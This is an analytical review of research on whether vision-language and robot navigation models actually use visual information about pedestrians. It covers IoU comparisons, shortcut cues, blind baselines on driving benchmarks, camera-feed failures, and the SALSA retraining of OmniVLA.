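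Images without people are a more serious problem. Some of the 315 minimum-danger images may show an empty corridor, which has no true box to compare with. The paper doesn't explain whether the researchers left such images out or gave them an IoU of 0. If they gave them 0, each empty corridor that a model labelled correctly would lower its average IoU.

Scoring empty images as 0 could hide a difference in box accuracy, as an invented example shows. If 40 of 100 correctly labelled images are empty and score 0, and the other 60 have a mean IoU of 0.34, the overall mean is 0.204. If 10 of 100 incorrectly labelled images are empty, and the other 90 have a mean IoU of 0.239, the overall mean is 0.215. These match the reported averages, but on images with people, the boxes are clearly better when the label is right.

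In images with several people, a box around one pedestrian also gets an IoU of 0 if the researchers chose the person next to them as the true target. The model would have found a person, though perhaps not the one who mattered most.

A narrower comparison avoids two of these problems because it uses a single model and only high-danger images, which should all have someone close to the robot. Qwen's mean IoU on these images was 0.488 when it gave the right label and 0.464 when it gave a lower one. The difference is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

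When Qwen missed a high-danger situation, its box overlapped the person about as well as when it caught one. It often seems to have located the person but output too low a danger level. The overlap scores may understate how accurate its boxes are if the true boxes are JRDB's own, because those include hidden parts of the body.

Rudas and Kuzmenko don't report how many images fell into each of the four outcomes. A rough estimate is possible for Qwen before fine-tuning, which labelled 28 per cent of the images correctly and drew a box with an IoU above 0.5 in 54.5 per cent of cases. If label and box were unrelated, the 1,243 images would divide like this:

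| | IoU above 0.5 | IoU of 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 190 | 158 |
| Label wrong | 488 | 407 |

Nearly half of the 348 correct labels (158) would come with a poor box, though some of those boxes would still partly cover the person. Counting only boxes that miss the person entirely (an IoU of 0) lowers that number to about 75. On either count, the most common outcome would be a reasonable box with the wrong label. The estimate assumes every image contains a person, so the real counts could differ considerably.

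### Many of the correct labels were probably luck

Random guesses among four danger levels would be right a quarter of the time. The model's accuracy was 28 per cent, so chance could explain the vast majority of its correct labels.

Suppose a model finds the person in 4 of 100 images and works out the correct danger level from their position, then labels the other 96 images at random. About 24 of the random labels will be correct by chance, so only 4 of the model's roughly 28 correct labels will come from locating the person.

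The boxes on those 24 images should be no better than the boxes on the wrongly labelled ones. Let both groups have a mean IoU of 0.45, and let the model draw good boxes, with an IoU of 0.70, on the 4 images where it used the person's position. The mean for all correct labels is

(4 × 0.70 + 24 × 0.45) / 28 = 0.486

The difference between correctly and wrongly labelled images would be under 0.04 even if every correct label that wasn't luck depended on finding the person. For Qwen on high-danger images, the difference was 0.024. When label accuracy is this close to chance, the experiment can't distinguish a model that never uses people's positions from one that uses them for the few labels it gets right other than by luck.

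A more accurate model would make the same comparison more informative. If it labelled 80 per cent of the images correctly and its boxes were still no better on those images than on the rest, luck could explain only a small part of the result.

### A written box need not show what the answer relied on

Even with better labels, the comparison would rest on the assumption that the box a model writes shows what the model used to choose its label. Several experiments give reasons to doubt this assumption.

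VLMs produce their output in sequence, so if a model writes the danger level before the box, the box can't have influenced it. The order also affects the scores. *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, including the same Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on questions about everyday photographs. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered first and then drew the box, 72 per cent of its answers and 49 per cent of its boxes were correct. When it had to draw the box first, 68 per cent of its boxes were correct but only 29 per cent of its answers, partly because it often failed to follow the required format.

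A model that draws the box first doesn't necessarily use it either. Wu and colleagues show examples of an InternVL model boxing the wrong region and then answering correctly.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's answers depend on the part of the image it selects. The researchers used DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that can select part of an image, receive an enlarged view of it and then continue reasoning. They replaced the enlarged view with one from a wrong part of the image. On a test of finding small objects in large pictures, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner, and neither drop was statistically significant. When the researchers instead inserted mistakes into the models' written reasoning, accuracy fell by 13.1 and 8.2 points, respectively.

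The models still had the original image, so they may have found the evidence there. But anyone who assumed the answer came from the selected region would have been wrong in most cases. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to training that rewarded the models for zooming in, even on the wrong place.

Fine-tuning can evidently also leave a model able to answer questions but unable to write down a location. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) reports that after researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the answers to questions about medical images, the model produced no readable box for any of 418 test items. Adding a small amount of training on boxes restored them, with a mean IoU of 0.36, and the answers remained as accurate as before.

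A model can also write the wrong box even though its internal activations point towards the right object. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, trained a linear map to predict a model's box from its internal activations just before it wrote the coordinates. The map was a crude locator. Across three models, its boxes were correct in 39 to 47 per cent of cases, against 85 to 88 per cent for the boxes the models wrote. Yet when a written box landed on the wrong object, the predicted box lay partway towards the right one. An IoU of 0 therefore doesn't prove that the model's activations contained no information about the person.

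In the study that reported high scores for written boxes, the models had only to find an object that a phrase described, which is simpler than choosing the person who makes a scene dangerous and judging how dangerous it is. Some of the bad boxes in the robot experiment could come from its harder task, and others from the coordinate format, since some models use pixels and others use a scale from 0 to 1,000. InternVL's boxes touched the true box about 60 per cent of the time but overlapped it by more than half in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases. Very large boxes or coordinates on the wrong scale could produce that pattern.

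### The way of asking changes the result

Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, measured all four outcomes directly. They asked multiple-choice questions about one object among many similar ones, such as a particular plant on a balcony full of plants. They also asked the model to locate the object, either by writing its coordinates or by choosing one of four boxes marked on the image. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer and larger relative of the Qwen model in the robot experiment:

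| Outcome | Writes coordinates | Chooses a marked box |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right location | 14.5% | 32.6% |
| Right answer, wrong or no location | 33.3% | 12.9% |
| Wrong answer, right location | 9.9% | 35.8% |
| Wrong answer, wrong or no location | 42.2% | 18.7% |

When the model wrote coordinates, 70 per cent of its right answers came without a right location, compared with 28 per cent when it chose one of four marked boxes. The model and the questions were the same, so this share depends partly on the test format. A random guess finds the right location 25 per cent of the time with boxes and about 9 per cent with coordinates. Mundra and colleagues think this accounts for much of the difference between the two shares.

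Unlike the robot experiment, this one found a link between locating an object correctly and answering correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 59 per cent of questions correctly when it wrote the right coordinates, and 44 per cent when it did not. The researchers do not conclude that the right coordinates caused the better answers, because an object that is hard to find may also be hard to answer questions about.

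Changing the image gives more direct evidence than asking the model for a bounding box. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) proposed giving a model all the objects in an image, then only the relevant ones, and then only the irrelevant ones. The answer should stay the same when the model gets only the relevant objects and change when it gets only the irrelevant ones. A robot version would use counterfactual pairs of images.

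### How much of the robot result survives?

The danger labels are uncertain. The definitions of "high" and "moderate" both include part of the personal space, so someone a metre away could reasonably fall into either class. "High" also means that a collision or discomfort is unavoidable without immediate action. That depends on how the robot and the person are moving, which a single image doesn't show. Wrong or arguable labels push every model's score towards chance. JRDB includes lidar data, so another team could check the hand-made labels against measured distances.

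Some of the reported averages are also inconsistent. The simple prompt's average weighted F1 is 0.303, higher than the 0.290 of the best single combination of model, prompt and training, but an average can't exceed its highest member. Rudas and Kuzmenko may have combined all the predictions before computing the score, which could produce a higher value. That would not explain why the mean IoU is 0.18 when averaged over the three prompts but 0.21 when averaged over the rows for models and training stages. These inconsistencies make the differences between prompts hard to interpret, but the comparison of Qwen's boxes on the high-danger images it caught and those it missed doesn't depend on the averages.

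The models are also small, and far stronger ones exist. Rudas and Kuzmenko call for tests on larger models, but size alone may not solve the problem. Among cases in which a model got the answer, the box or both right, Wu and colleagues measured how often it got both. When the answer came first, the share was 57 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 39 per cent for the larger 72B version, though both models are now old.

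Newer experiments with more images won't settle the question if they score only the labels. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) had Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision label 34,912 frames from three sets of robot recordings as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen classified the frames best, while InternVL was better at early warnings in several settings. Accuracy and timing both matter for a safety monitor, but a model could do well on both without locating the person.

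The robot experiment supports the conclusion that a correct danger label is no evidence that the model found the person. A wrong label isn't evidence that it overlooked them either, because Qwen's boxes were almost as good on the high-danger images it mislabeled as on those it labeled correctly. The experiment can't support the broader claim that these models ignore where people are.

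## How can a model answer correctly without using the image?

The models that Rudas and Kuzmenko tested on danger levels did barely better than chance, so luck could explain most of their correct labels. Luck can't explain a high score on a long test, but a model with such a score still may not be using the image, because something else in its input or training may predict the right answer. Researchers call this a shortcut, a cue that tends to occur with the right answer in the test data but isn't what makes the answer right.

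### Five shortcuts

| Shortcut | Example in navigation | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Common answers | Most training examples end in "go straight", so the model outputs that | Someone steps into the path |
| Hints in the question | "How should the robot pass the man on the left?" gives away where he is | The question doesn't mention him |
| Background cues | Café tables usually mean that people are close, so the model flags danger | One person stands in a bare corridor |
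| The robot's own speed or heading | Human drivers slow down near people, so a low speed predicts "person nearby" | The robot is moving fast because it missed the person |
| Memorised test items | The training data included the test pictures and their answers | The robot enters a new building |

An ordinary test won't expose a shortcut if the cue and the right answer nearly always occur together in it.

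The vehicle's own motion is an especially strong cue. A driving prompt in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) includes camera images, the car's current speed of 3.72 metres per second, and its positions over the past three seconds. The model has to predict the car's path for the next three seconds. The car moved 3.66 metres forward in the last second, so extending that motion puts it about 3.7 metres further on after one second and 11 metres after three. This would be a good prediction on most roads, but it doesn't use the images, so it would be the same if a child had just run in front of the car.

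### Blind baselines

The simplest way to look for shortcuts is to leave out the images and count how many answers the model still gets right, a test called a blind baseline. In 2019, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk argued for comparisons with models given only one type of input, including for vision-and-language navigation, in which a program follows written directions through a building. Random guessing is a weak comparison because it can't use patterns in the data, such as how often the next step is forward.

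Driving research has had a similar problem. In the title of a 2024 paper, Li, Yu and colleagues asked whether "ego status", the car's own motion, is all a planner needs in open-loop tests. These tests compare a planned path with a recorded one, and the car never carries out the plan. According to *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), earlier work found that planners can score surprisingly well using only the car's own motion. Severely damaging the images barely changed the planners' output, but changing the speed they received changed it a lot.

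Some newer benchmarks include a blind baseline from the start. *SAW-Bench* (2026) uses a language model that receives only the question, the instructions and the answer options. *Lost on Campus* (2026), a navigation benchmark, reports that on its diagnostic questions, Qwen3.5-27B without images scored about as well as random guessing or always choosing the most common answer, so the wording of those questions contains few clues to the answers. For the navigation task itself, the benchmark compares models with a program that moves forward half the time and otherwise acts at random.

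### DriveBench: the same questions with black images

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 12 VLMs. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions and 19,200 frames in 17 input conditions: clean images, 15 kinds of damage such as fog or a failed camera, and black images that leave the model with only the text. The benchmark is less varied than it looks, because the frames show only 200 moments, from six cameras in 16 versions each (200 × 6 × 16 = 19,200), and the basic set has only 1,261 questions.

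A language model marked the answers from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and the average over all 12 models.

| Task | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, black | Average, clean | Average, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: what is there and how it is moving | 35.4 | 36.5 | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| Prediction: what other road users will do | 51.3 | 49.1 | 40.7 | 24.4 |
| Planning: what the car should do | 75.8 | 73.2 | 51.9 | 47.4 |
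| Behaviour: the car's own steering and speed | 45.4 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 29.6 |

GPT-4o did about as well without images as with them. The average score across models also held up for perception and planning, but it fell by 40 per cent for prediction and 23 per cent for behaviour, so Xie and colleagues go too far in describing this as a pattern across tasks and models. Qwen2-VL-72B's prediction score dropped from 49.4 to 5.6. A low score without images may be a good sign, because a model should decline to answer when the picture is missing. The prediction averages are also less certain because that task has only 61 questions.

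The multiple-choice questions are easier to interpret. In the perception set, the model must say whether an object is going ahead, turning left or turning right, and "going ahead" is the correct answer half the time.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, black |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

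LLaVA-1.5 always answered "going ahead". Human volunteers got 93.3 per cent right on a sample of the clean images, so the images do contain the answer. But even with the images, the best model in the table scored only ten points higher than LLaVA-1.5 did with its constant answer, so removing them would lower its accuracy only a little.

### Where the blind answers came from

Common answers were a bigger problem in DriveLM, the dataset Xie and colleagues took their questions from. About 79 per cent of its answers about the car's future movement were "going straight", so the researchers resampled the questions to make the answers more balanced.

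Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the original, skewed data. They report that it answered 95.6 per cent of DriveLM's perception questions correctly with images, 90.7 per cent with its visual features set to zero, and only 64.9 per cent with black images. A black image is still an input, and it may have disrupted the model's tendency to choose the most common answer. A blind score can therefore depend heavily on how researchers remove the picture.

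The questions also contained hints, because they identified an object by its camera and its position in the image. An object near the centre of the front camera's image is probably a vehicle driving ahead. In a second version, the researchers drew a red box around the object and left its position out of the text. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy with black images then fell from 56.5 to 50.0 per cent, the same as it would get by always choosing "going ahead".

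None of these experiments isolates background cues, but one example from the first version of the study is suggestive. Xie and colleagues covered the images with simulated water splashes and asked models which objects mattered. Two models listed traffic lights and pedestrians, although neither was visible. The scene did contain a red light and someone on a bicycle. The answers were partly right because such things are common on roads, and they scored 60 and 58 out of 100.

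Better marking only partly helps. Many driving benchmarks use ROUGE-L, which compares an answer's wording with a reference answer. The fine-tuned model scored best on it, largely because it had learned the dataset's phrasing. Xie and colleagues therefore gave their marking model detailed criteria, the question and a description of the object. In one example, the same answer scored 86 when the marking model had only the criteria and the reference answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had the description as well. The first DriveBench table uses this stricter method, and GPT-4o still scores about as well with black images as with clean ones.

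### Models that describe missing pictures

The DriveBench models are now old. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, though stronger models have since appeared. They asked the models 200 questions about pictures, such as what kind of fracture an X-ray shows, without attaching a picture or mentioning that it was missing. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

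The researchers then ran four models on six image and video benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy.

A model can get some answers right without the image by guessing. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with four options, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0 per cent with images and 47.9 per cent without, so it kept 63 per cent of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, about a third of its score with images. Subtracting 25 from both scores shows that GPT-5.1 kept about 45 per cent of its advantage over random guessing (22.9 / 51.0), which is still a lot for a test of visual understanding.

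GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in this comparison when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They suspect that the model exploits hidden patterns in the questions when it responds as if it had the image, and reasons more cautiously when told to guess, but they haven't identified the mechanism. If they are right, researchers who tell a model that the image is missing will underestimate how many questions it can answer without one.

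Memorisation seems to contribute too. Just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that the models had learned its patterns, and perhaps some of its questions, from their training data. Recordings such as JRDB and SCAND are public, so a robot test built on them could also have this problem.

Researchers can also deliberately train a text-only model to learn a benchmark's patterns. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on a benchmark's questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored all the frontier models they tested, and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

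One proposed remedy is to remove every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. With three models, this left 23 to 26 per cent of the questions in three benchmarks. But the method also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. Three models guessing independently at random would eliminate 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³) of questions with five options. The method eliminated 77 per cent of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question. GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4 per cent on the rest with images, which is below chance. This score understates how well it can use images, because the remaining questions are all ones it got wrong without them.

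### If a robot's camera feed is lost or frozen

Asadi and colleagues warn that if software drops an image before it reaches the model, the model may invent the image's contents and answer anyway. They did not test a robot, but the same thing could happen on one if a cable comes loose. A VLM asked "Is the path clear?" may then describe an empty corridor without having received a picture.

The closest experiment is DriveBench's failed-camera condition, in which some of the images are black. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the perception questions was 59.0 per cent with clean images and 58.0 per cent with failed cameras, so its score gave almost no sign of the fault. When the question mentioned the fault, accuracy fell by 21 points. Xie and colleagues found that models warned this way more often answered that they couldn't tell. Such answers would be an improvement on a robot, but its software can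 only include the warning if it has already detected the fault.

A frozen feed is harder to notice than a black one, because the image looks normal. A model could describe the image accurately and still be wrong about what is in front of the robot. If the feed freezes for two seconds, a robot and a pedestrian approaching each other at walking pace come almost 6 metres closer while the image still shows an empty corridor. A single image doesn't show how old it is, so the software around the model has to check, for instance by comparing the image's timestamp with the current time.

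In a system like VLM-Social-Nav, the detector would find nothing in a black image, so the software would never call the VLM. If the image froze with a pedestrian in view, the software would keep calling the VLM, which would keep advising the robot on how to pass someone who may have left.

### Passing a blind test doesn't mean ignoring the image

A blind score shows that a model can pass a test without the pictures, but not what it does when it has them. The model may still use the pictures to answer questions it could answer without them.

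A model can also get similar scores with and without images while answering different questions correctly. GPT-4o got 118 of DriveBench's 200 multiple-choice perception questions right with images and 119 without. The two sets of correct answers could cover nearly the same questions or share as few as 37 (118 + 119 − 200). Only comparing the individual answers would show how often the image changed the model's choice.

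On some tests, removing the images lowers scores a lot. In *PAVE*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three VLMs to help blind and partially sighted people, who film their surroundings and ask questions about them. The test has 1,091 questions.

| Model | Full video | Last frame only | No frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 66.1% | 59.3% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 63.1% | 58.4% | 27.1% |
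| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.3% | 55.4% | 31.0% |

Without frames, accuracy fell by 24 to 39 percentage points. Real questions from people who can't see the answer probably contain fewer hints than questions a researcher writes while looking at the picture. The models still answered 27 to 31 per cent of the questions correctly without frames, so Li and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the models rely strictly on visual evidence.

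A model can also rely on images too much. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, trained a small VLA for a robot arm on short instructions such as moving up or down. They kept the instruction the same and changed the image, testing 100 cases per condition.

| Image | Movements in the instructed direction |
|---|---|
| The one that belongs to the instruction | 98% |
| None | 63% |
| Same scene, but not paired with the instruction | 66% |
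| From a recording of the opposite movement | 35% |

Choosing between the two directions at random would be correct 50 per cent of the time. When the image and the instruction conflicted, the arm followed the image more often than the instruction. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which each recording contains hundreds of images but only one instruction. A delivery robot with the same weakness might drive on when told to wait because its camera shows a clear path.

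This is evidence that the policy used the image, but not that it used the right part. It may have learned that a certain arrangement of objects in the image usually goes with moving up, which would still be a shortcut.

### How one team found and removed a shortcut

In *InfraVLA*, Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of why a navigation model learns a shortcut. They extended OmniVLA with views from four ceiling cameras in a simulated warehouse. In one task, the robot had to reach a named object that only those cameras could see. It succeeded in 34 per cent of runs without the ceiling views and 36 per cent with them, so the model was barely using those views.

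The reason is that the model could predict most recorded movements without the new cameras. Vierling and colleagues express what a model can gain by using an input as

H(A | X) − H(A | X, Z) = I(A; Z | X)

Here A is the robot's next action, X is what its own camera shows, and Z is the extra information (the ceiling views and the instruction). H measures the remaining uncertainty about the action. The difference, I, is how much Z reduces that uncertainty, and also the most that using Z can reduce the average training error.

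Suppose that 98 of 100 recorded steps continue along an aisle, and the other two are choices between left and right that depend on Z. Each choice carries one bit of information, so using Z saves only 0.02 bits per step on average. If such choices make up half of the training examples instead, using Z saves 0.5 bits per step. Vierling and colleagues similarly raised the share of decision points from 5.7 to 50 per cent, and the robot then succeeded in every test run.

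Similarly, if the drivers in a dataset rarely had to stop or swerve for anyone, a model that ignores pedestrians makes few errors in training.

In another task, the robot had to choose a route around aisles blocked by forklifts. Even after being shown more decision points, the model took the shortest route in only 44 per cent of runs, compared with 56 per cent for a model without ceiling cameras. The researchers traced this to the robot's heading. In the demonstrations, every crossing to the opposite aisle began with the same slight turn at the same spot, so the model had learned to cross whenever the robot's own camera showed that it had turned slightly, whether or not the aisle ahead was blocked.

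A test confirmed this by combining the robot's own view from one run with the ceiling views from another, similar in principle to replacing a person in an image. The predicted path followed the heading, not the ceiling views.

To break the link, the researchers let the robot drive until it left the demonstrated path, then had a planning program steer it back. Training on these recoveries showed the model many slight turns that did not lead to a crossing. Just six recoveries raised the success rate from 78 to 100 per cent and the share of shortest routes from 44 to 92 per cent. The same amount of training on more decision points, without recoveries, gave a success rate of 75 per cent.

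In a separate test, the researchers left two patterns of blocked aisles out of the training data. Recovery training raised success on those patterns from 33 to 89 per cent, so the model had not simply memorised the routes. Each result comes from a single training run in one simulated warehouse, and the obstacles were parked forklifts, not people.

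## Does a navigation model that registers a person act on it?

A navigation model can hold information about a person in front of the robot without that information affecting the path it outputs. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues reported this failure in OmniVLA, the navigation VLA with 7 billion parameters. Their paper, *Act on What You See*, also presents SALSA, a method that retrains the model so that its paths depend on whether an obstacle is a person.

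### Replacing pedestrians with bollards

The researchers started with SCAND frames in which a pedestrian was close enough to affect the robot's route. One program detected the pedestrian, a second traced their outline, and an image generator filled the outline with one of seven objects, such as a traffic cone, a fire hydrant or a stone bollard. The rest of the scene stayed the same. The researchers then compared the paths that OmniVLA predicted for the original and edited images.

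OmniVLA showed no systematic difference between people and objects in how much it slowed down, how much room it left, or how it went around them.

OmniVLA did take a wider detour when the researchers made the same pedestrian, in the same spot, stand out more from the background. On a real pavement, someone in a bright yellow jacket might therefore get more room than someone in a grey coat in front of a grey wall.

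### What the probes found

These comparisons don't show whether OmniVLA never distinguished people from objects or did so in its early layers without any effect on the path. Wang and colleagues therefore trained linear probes on the activations at each layer. The probes distinguished scenes with people from scenes with objects, most clearly around layer 9 and less clearly towards the last layer, which feeds the part of the model that outputs the path. Other probes predicted, with about 74 per cent accuracy at every layer, whether the robot was about to come too close to something.

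The researchers conclude that both kinds of information are "unused, not absent". A probe alone can't establish this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying what happens inside models, warns that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that a complex probe may work out something the network itself doesn't use. This risk is lower with a linear probe.

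There is fairly good evidence that the model registers the difference between people and objects without acting on it, because probes could detect the difference and the paths did not vary with it. But the images with people were original photographs, while the images with objects were partly generated, so the probes could have picked up traces of the editing.

The 74 per cent for danger is harder to interpret. The paper says that dangerous frames are rare in SCAND but doesn't say how many were in the probes' test data, so a program that always answered "safe" might have scored higher. The labels also cover any obstacle, so a probe might do well by recognising narrow places.

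### Retraining in two stages

The first stage of SALSA trains the model to leave more room for a person than for an object in the same place. The researchers connected the activations around layer 9 directly to the part that outputs the path, and trained on 26,663 pairs of images. These came from only 3,809 frames, each with seven different objects. Training tries to lower a number called the loss, which here has four parts:

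L = L_bc + λ_cf · L_cf + λ_sem · L_sem + λ_inv · L_inv

L_bc keeps the path close to the one the human driver took, and L_sem preserves what the model learned before. L_inv penalises the model for changing its path when only the pedestrian's clothing, pose, age or gender changes. The λ values are weights. The part that separates people from objects is

L_cf = max(0, 0.15 − (c_person − c_object))

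where c_person and c_object are the clearances in metres, meaning the shortest distance between the predicted path and an obstacle in each image. If the model passes a person at 0.90 metres and a bollard at 0.85, L_cf is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, and training pushes the two clearances further apart. Once the person gets 15 centimetres more than the bollard, L_cf is zero.

L_cf depends only on the difference between the two clearances, so the model can also lower it by passing closer to objects. Clearances of 0.80 metres for the person and 0.65 metres for the bollard make L_cf zero, although both are smaller than before. Only the other parts of the loss discourage the model from passing closer.

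The second stage deals with danger from any obstacle. SCAND is a continuous recording, so the researchers could look about one second ahead of each frame and check how close the robot came to an obstacle. That distance determined what the model should learn to do in that frame.

| Smallest clearance in the next second | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|
| Over 0.3 m | Follow the human driver's path |
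| 0.15 to 0.3 m | Take the clearest of 25 paths in different directions, at 30% of its length |
| Under 0.15 m | Stay where it is |

A shorter path over the same time means the robot moves more slowly. The dangerous frames counted five to ten times as much as the others in training because they were rare. A further penalty discouraged changes to the weights that mattered most for what the model had learned in the first stage.

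### Fewer near-collisions, mostly from keeping away from everything

Wang and colleagues tested the models on 4,902 frames from 13 SCAND recordings that they had not used for retraining. They counted a near-collision when the predicted path came within 0.6 metres of anything the lidar had detected, whether a person or a wall.

| Version | Near-collision frames | Average clearance | Pairs in which the model distinguished person from object |
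|---|---|---|---|
| Original OmniVLA | 2,460 | 0.79 m | 53% |
| First stage only | 2,580 | 0.68 m | 96% |
| Second stage only | 1,043 | 1.12 m | 36% |
| Both stages (SALSA) | 334 | 1.38 m | 93% |
| Both stages, no layer-9 connection | 326 | 1.41 m | 41% |

SALSA reduced near-collisions by 86 per cent. But the version that was best at distinguishing people from objects had the most near-collisions, and the version with the fewest near-collisions distinguished people from objects in only 41 per cent of pairs. A model can evidently learn either skill without the other. The first stage also reduced the average clearance, as one would expect if the model had widened the difference between its clearance for people and for objects partly by passing closer to objects.

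SALSA's average clearance was only 4.5 centimetres larger for people than for objects in the same place. That is less than a third of the 15 centimetres it was trained towards, and the paper doesn't give the difference required for a pair to count as correct. The average clearance from all obstacles grew by 60 centimetres, so the model probably gives pedestrians more room mostly because it keeps further away from everything. This may protect them from a collision, but it is not evidence that the robot treats them as people.

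Some of the improvement didn't require the danger labels either. When the researchers left them out and trained the model to copy the recorded paths instead, near-collisions still fell to 1,336.

A model can also have few near-collisions because it barely moves. NoMaD, an older navigation model, had only 511, but it covered 0.4 per cent of the distance towards the goal that the human drivers covered. SALSA covered 97 per cent, so a lack of movement doesn't explain its result. The original OmniVLA covered 109 per cent, and its longer paths may have brought it near a few more obstacles.

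The paper also highlights a 310 per cent increase in clearance on "danger frames", from 0.31 metres with OmniVLA to 1.25 metres with SALSA. There are 2,460 danger frames, the same number as OmniVLA's near-collisions, and the reported averages are consistent only if these are the same frames. OmniVLA's clearance on them is therefore low by definition, which exaggerates the improvement. A more informative result is that SALSA avoided a near-collision in 90 per cent of the danger frames and caused a new one in 3.6 per cent of the others.

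### What a test on recordings leaves out

The model predicted a path for each frame, but no robot moved. The researchers measured how close each path came to the points in a single laser scan taken at the same time. This measurement treats everyone as standing still, although a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second would be 1.4 metres away a second later. It also can't show whether people would step aside, stop or walk into the robot's new path.

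*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) notes that tests on recordings assume that the robot never gets into situations missing from the data and that people's goals stay the same. On a moving robot, each mistake changes what the camera records next and can make another more likely. A test that returns to the human driver's position for every frame doesn't let mistakes build up this way. In the paper's simple model, the probability of a mistake starts at ε₀ and rises by k with each mistake, so after (1 − ε₀) / k mistakes the robot makes one at every step. If ε₀ and k are both 0.05, this takes 19 mistakes.

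Wang and colleagues don't report how many near-collisions the human drivers' own paths would cause under the same rule, and the number might not be close to zero. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos* (2026) turned first-person videos of city walks into simulations. Replaying the route of the person filming produced a collision in 28 per cent of the episodes, mostly with pedestrians. The people filming presumably didn't collide that often, so errors in the estimated positions or a strict collision limit probably caused many of these collisions.

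*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight driving planners on recordings and in a simulation where other road users react. The rank correlation between the planners' collision scores on recordings and their driving scores in the simulation was only 0.45, where 1 would mean the same order. The planner with the best collision score came fifth in the simulation. This is limited evidence about safety, because the driving score also rewards progress and penalises slow driving, and the eight collision scores were all between 97.8 and 99.5.

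SALSA's test recordings may not have been new to the underlying model either. According to the project page by Hirose and colleagues, OmniVLA's original training data included SCAND. This probably doesn't explain the gap between the two versions, since both start from the same model, but both might do worse in an unfamiliar city.

### Trials on a four-legged robot

Wang and colleagues also ran both models on a four-legged robot with a single camera and no lidar. In one scenario, a person walked up to the robot and stopped in front of it. The original OmniVLA kept its heading until it was close to the person and then swerved, while SALSA began to turn earlier and took a smoother, wider path.

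Each model had five runs with a pedestrian. OmniVLA collided in one and reached the goal in one, while SALSA had no collisions and reached the goal every time. The difference in collisions could easily be luck, since a robot that collides in 20 per cent of runs has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of completing five without a collision. The difference in reaching the goal is less likely to be luck.

The results in a narrow corridor are stronger. OmniVLA collided in 4 of 13 runs and SALSA in none of 18, but the obstacles were objects, not people.

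The paper's introduction mentions a 76 per cent increase in "real-world pedestrian clearance", but the detailed results of the robot trials don't include clearance. The number matches the 75.9 per cent increase in average clearance from all obstacles on the SCAND recordings. The 86 per cent reduction in near-collisions also comes from the recordings. The robot trials support only the claim that SALSA completed a small number of runs more reliably. They didn't compare a person with an object in the same place, so they can't show that the robot gave people more room than objects.

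### Changing the activations

Retraining changes a model, so SALSA's success doesn't prove that the original OmniVLA already had the necessary information and failed to use it. The best evidence that it had the information comes from the layer-9 connection. Without the connection, the model distinguished people from objects in 41 per cent of pairs after both stages. With it, but without the penalty that protects the first stage, the model did so in 74 per cent. However, the connection may also have helped by giving the model a separate set of weights to train.

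A more direct method is to change a model's activations and see whether the movement changes. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) did this with models for robot arms in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. Their probes identified the kind of instruction a model had received with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet when they instructed π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, not to do a task, it completed the task in 97 per cent of 30 trials.

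The researchers then recorded π0.5's activations during one task and, while the model was doing another, copied them into the part that generates movement. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the path of the first task. This shows that the activations control the movement, which a successful probe would not show. The activations seem to represent a position in space more than an object. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording, a real arm went to the old position in all 50 trials.

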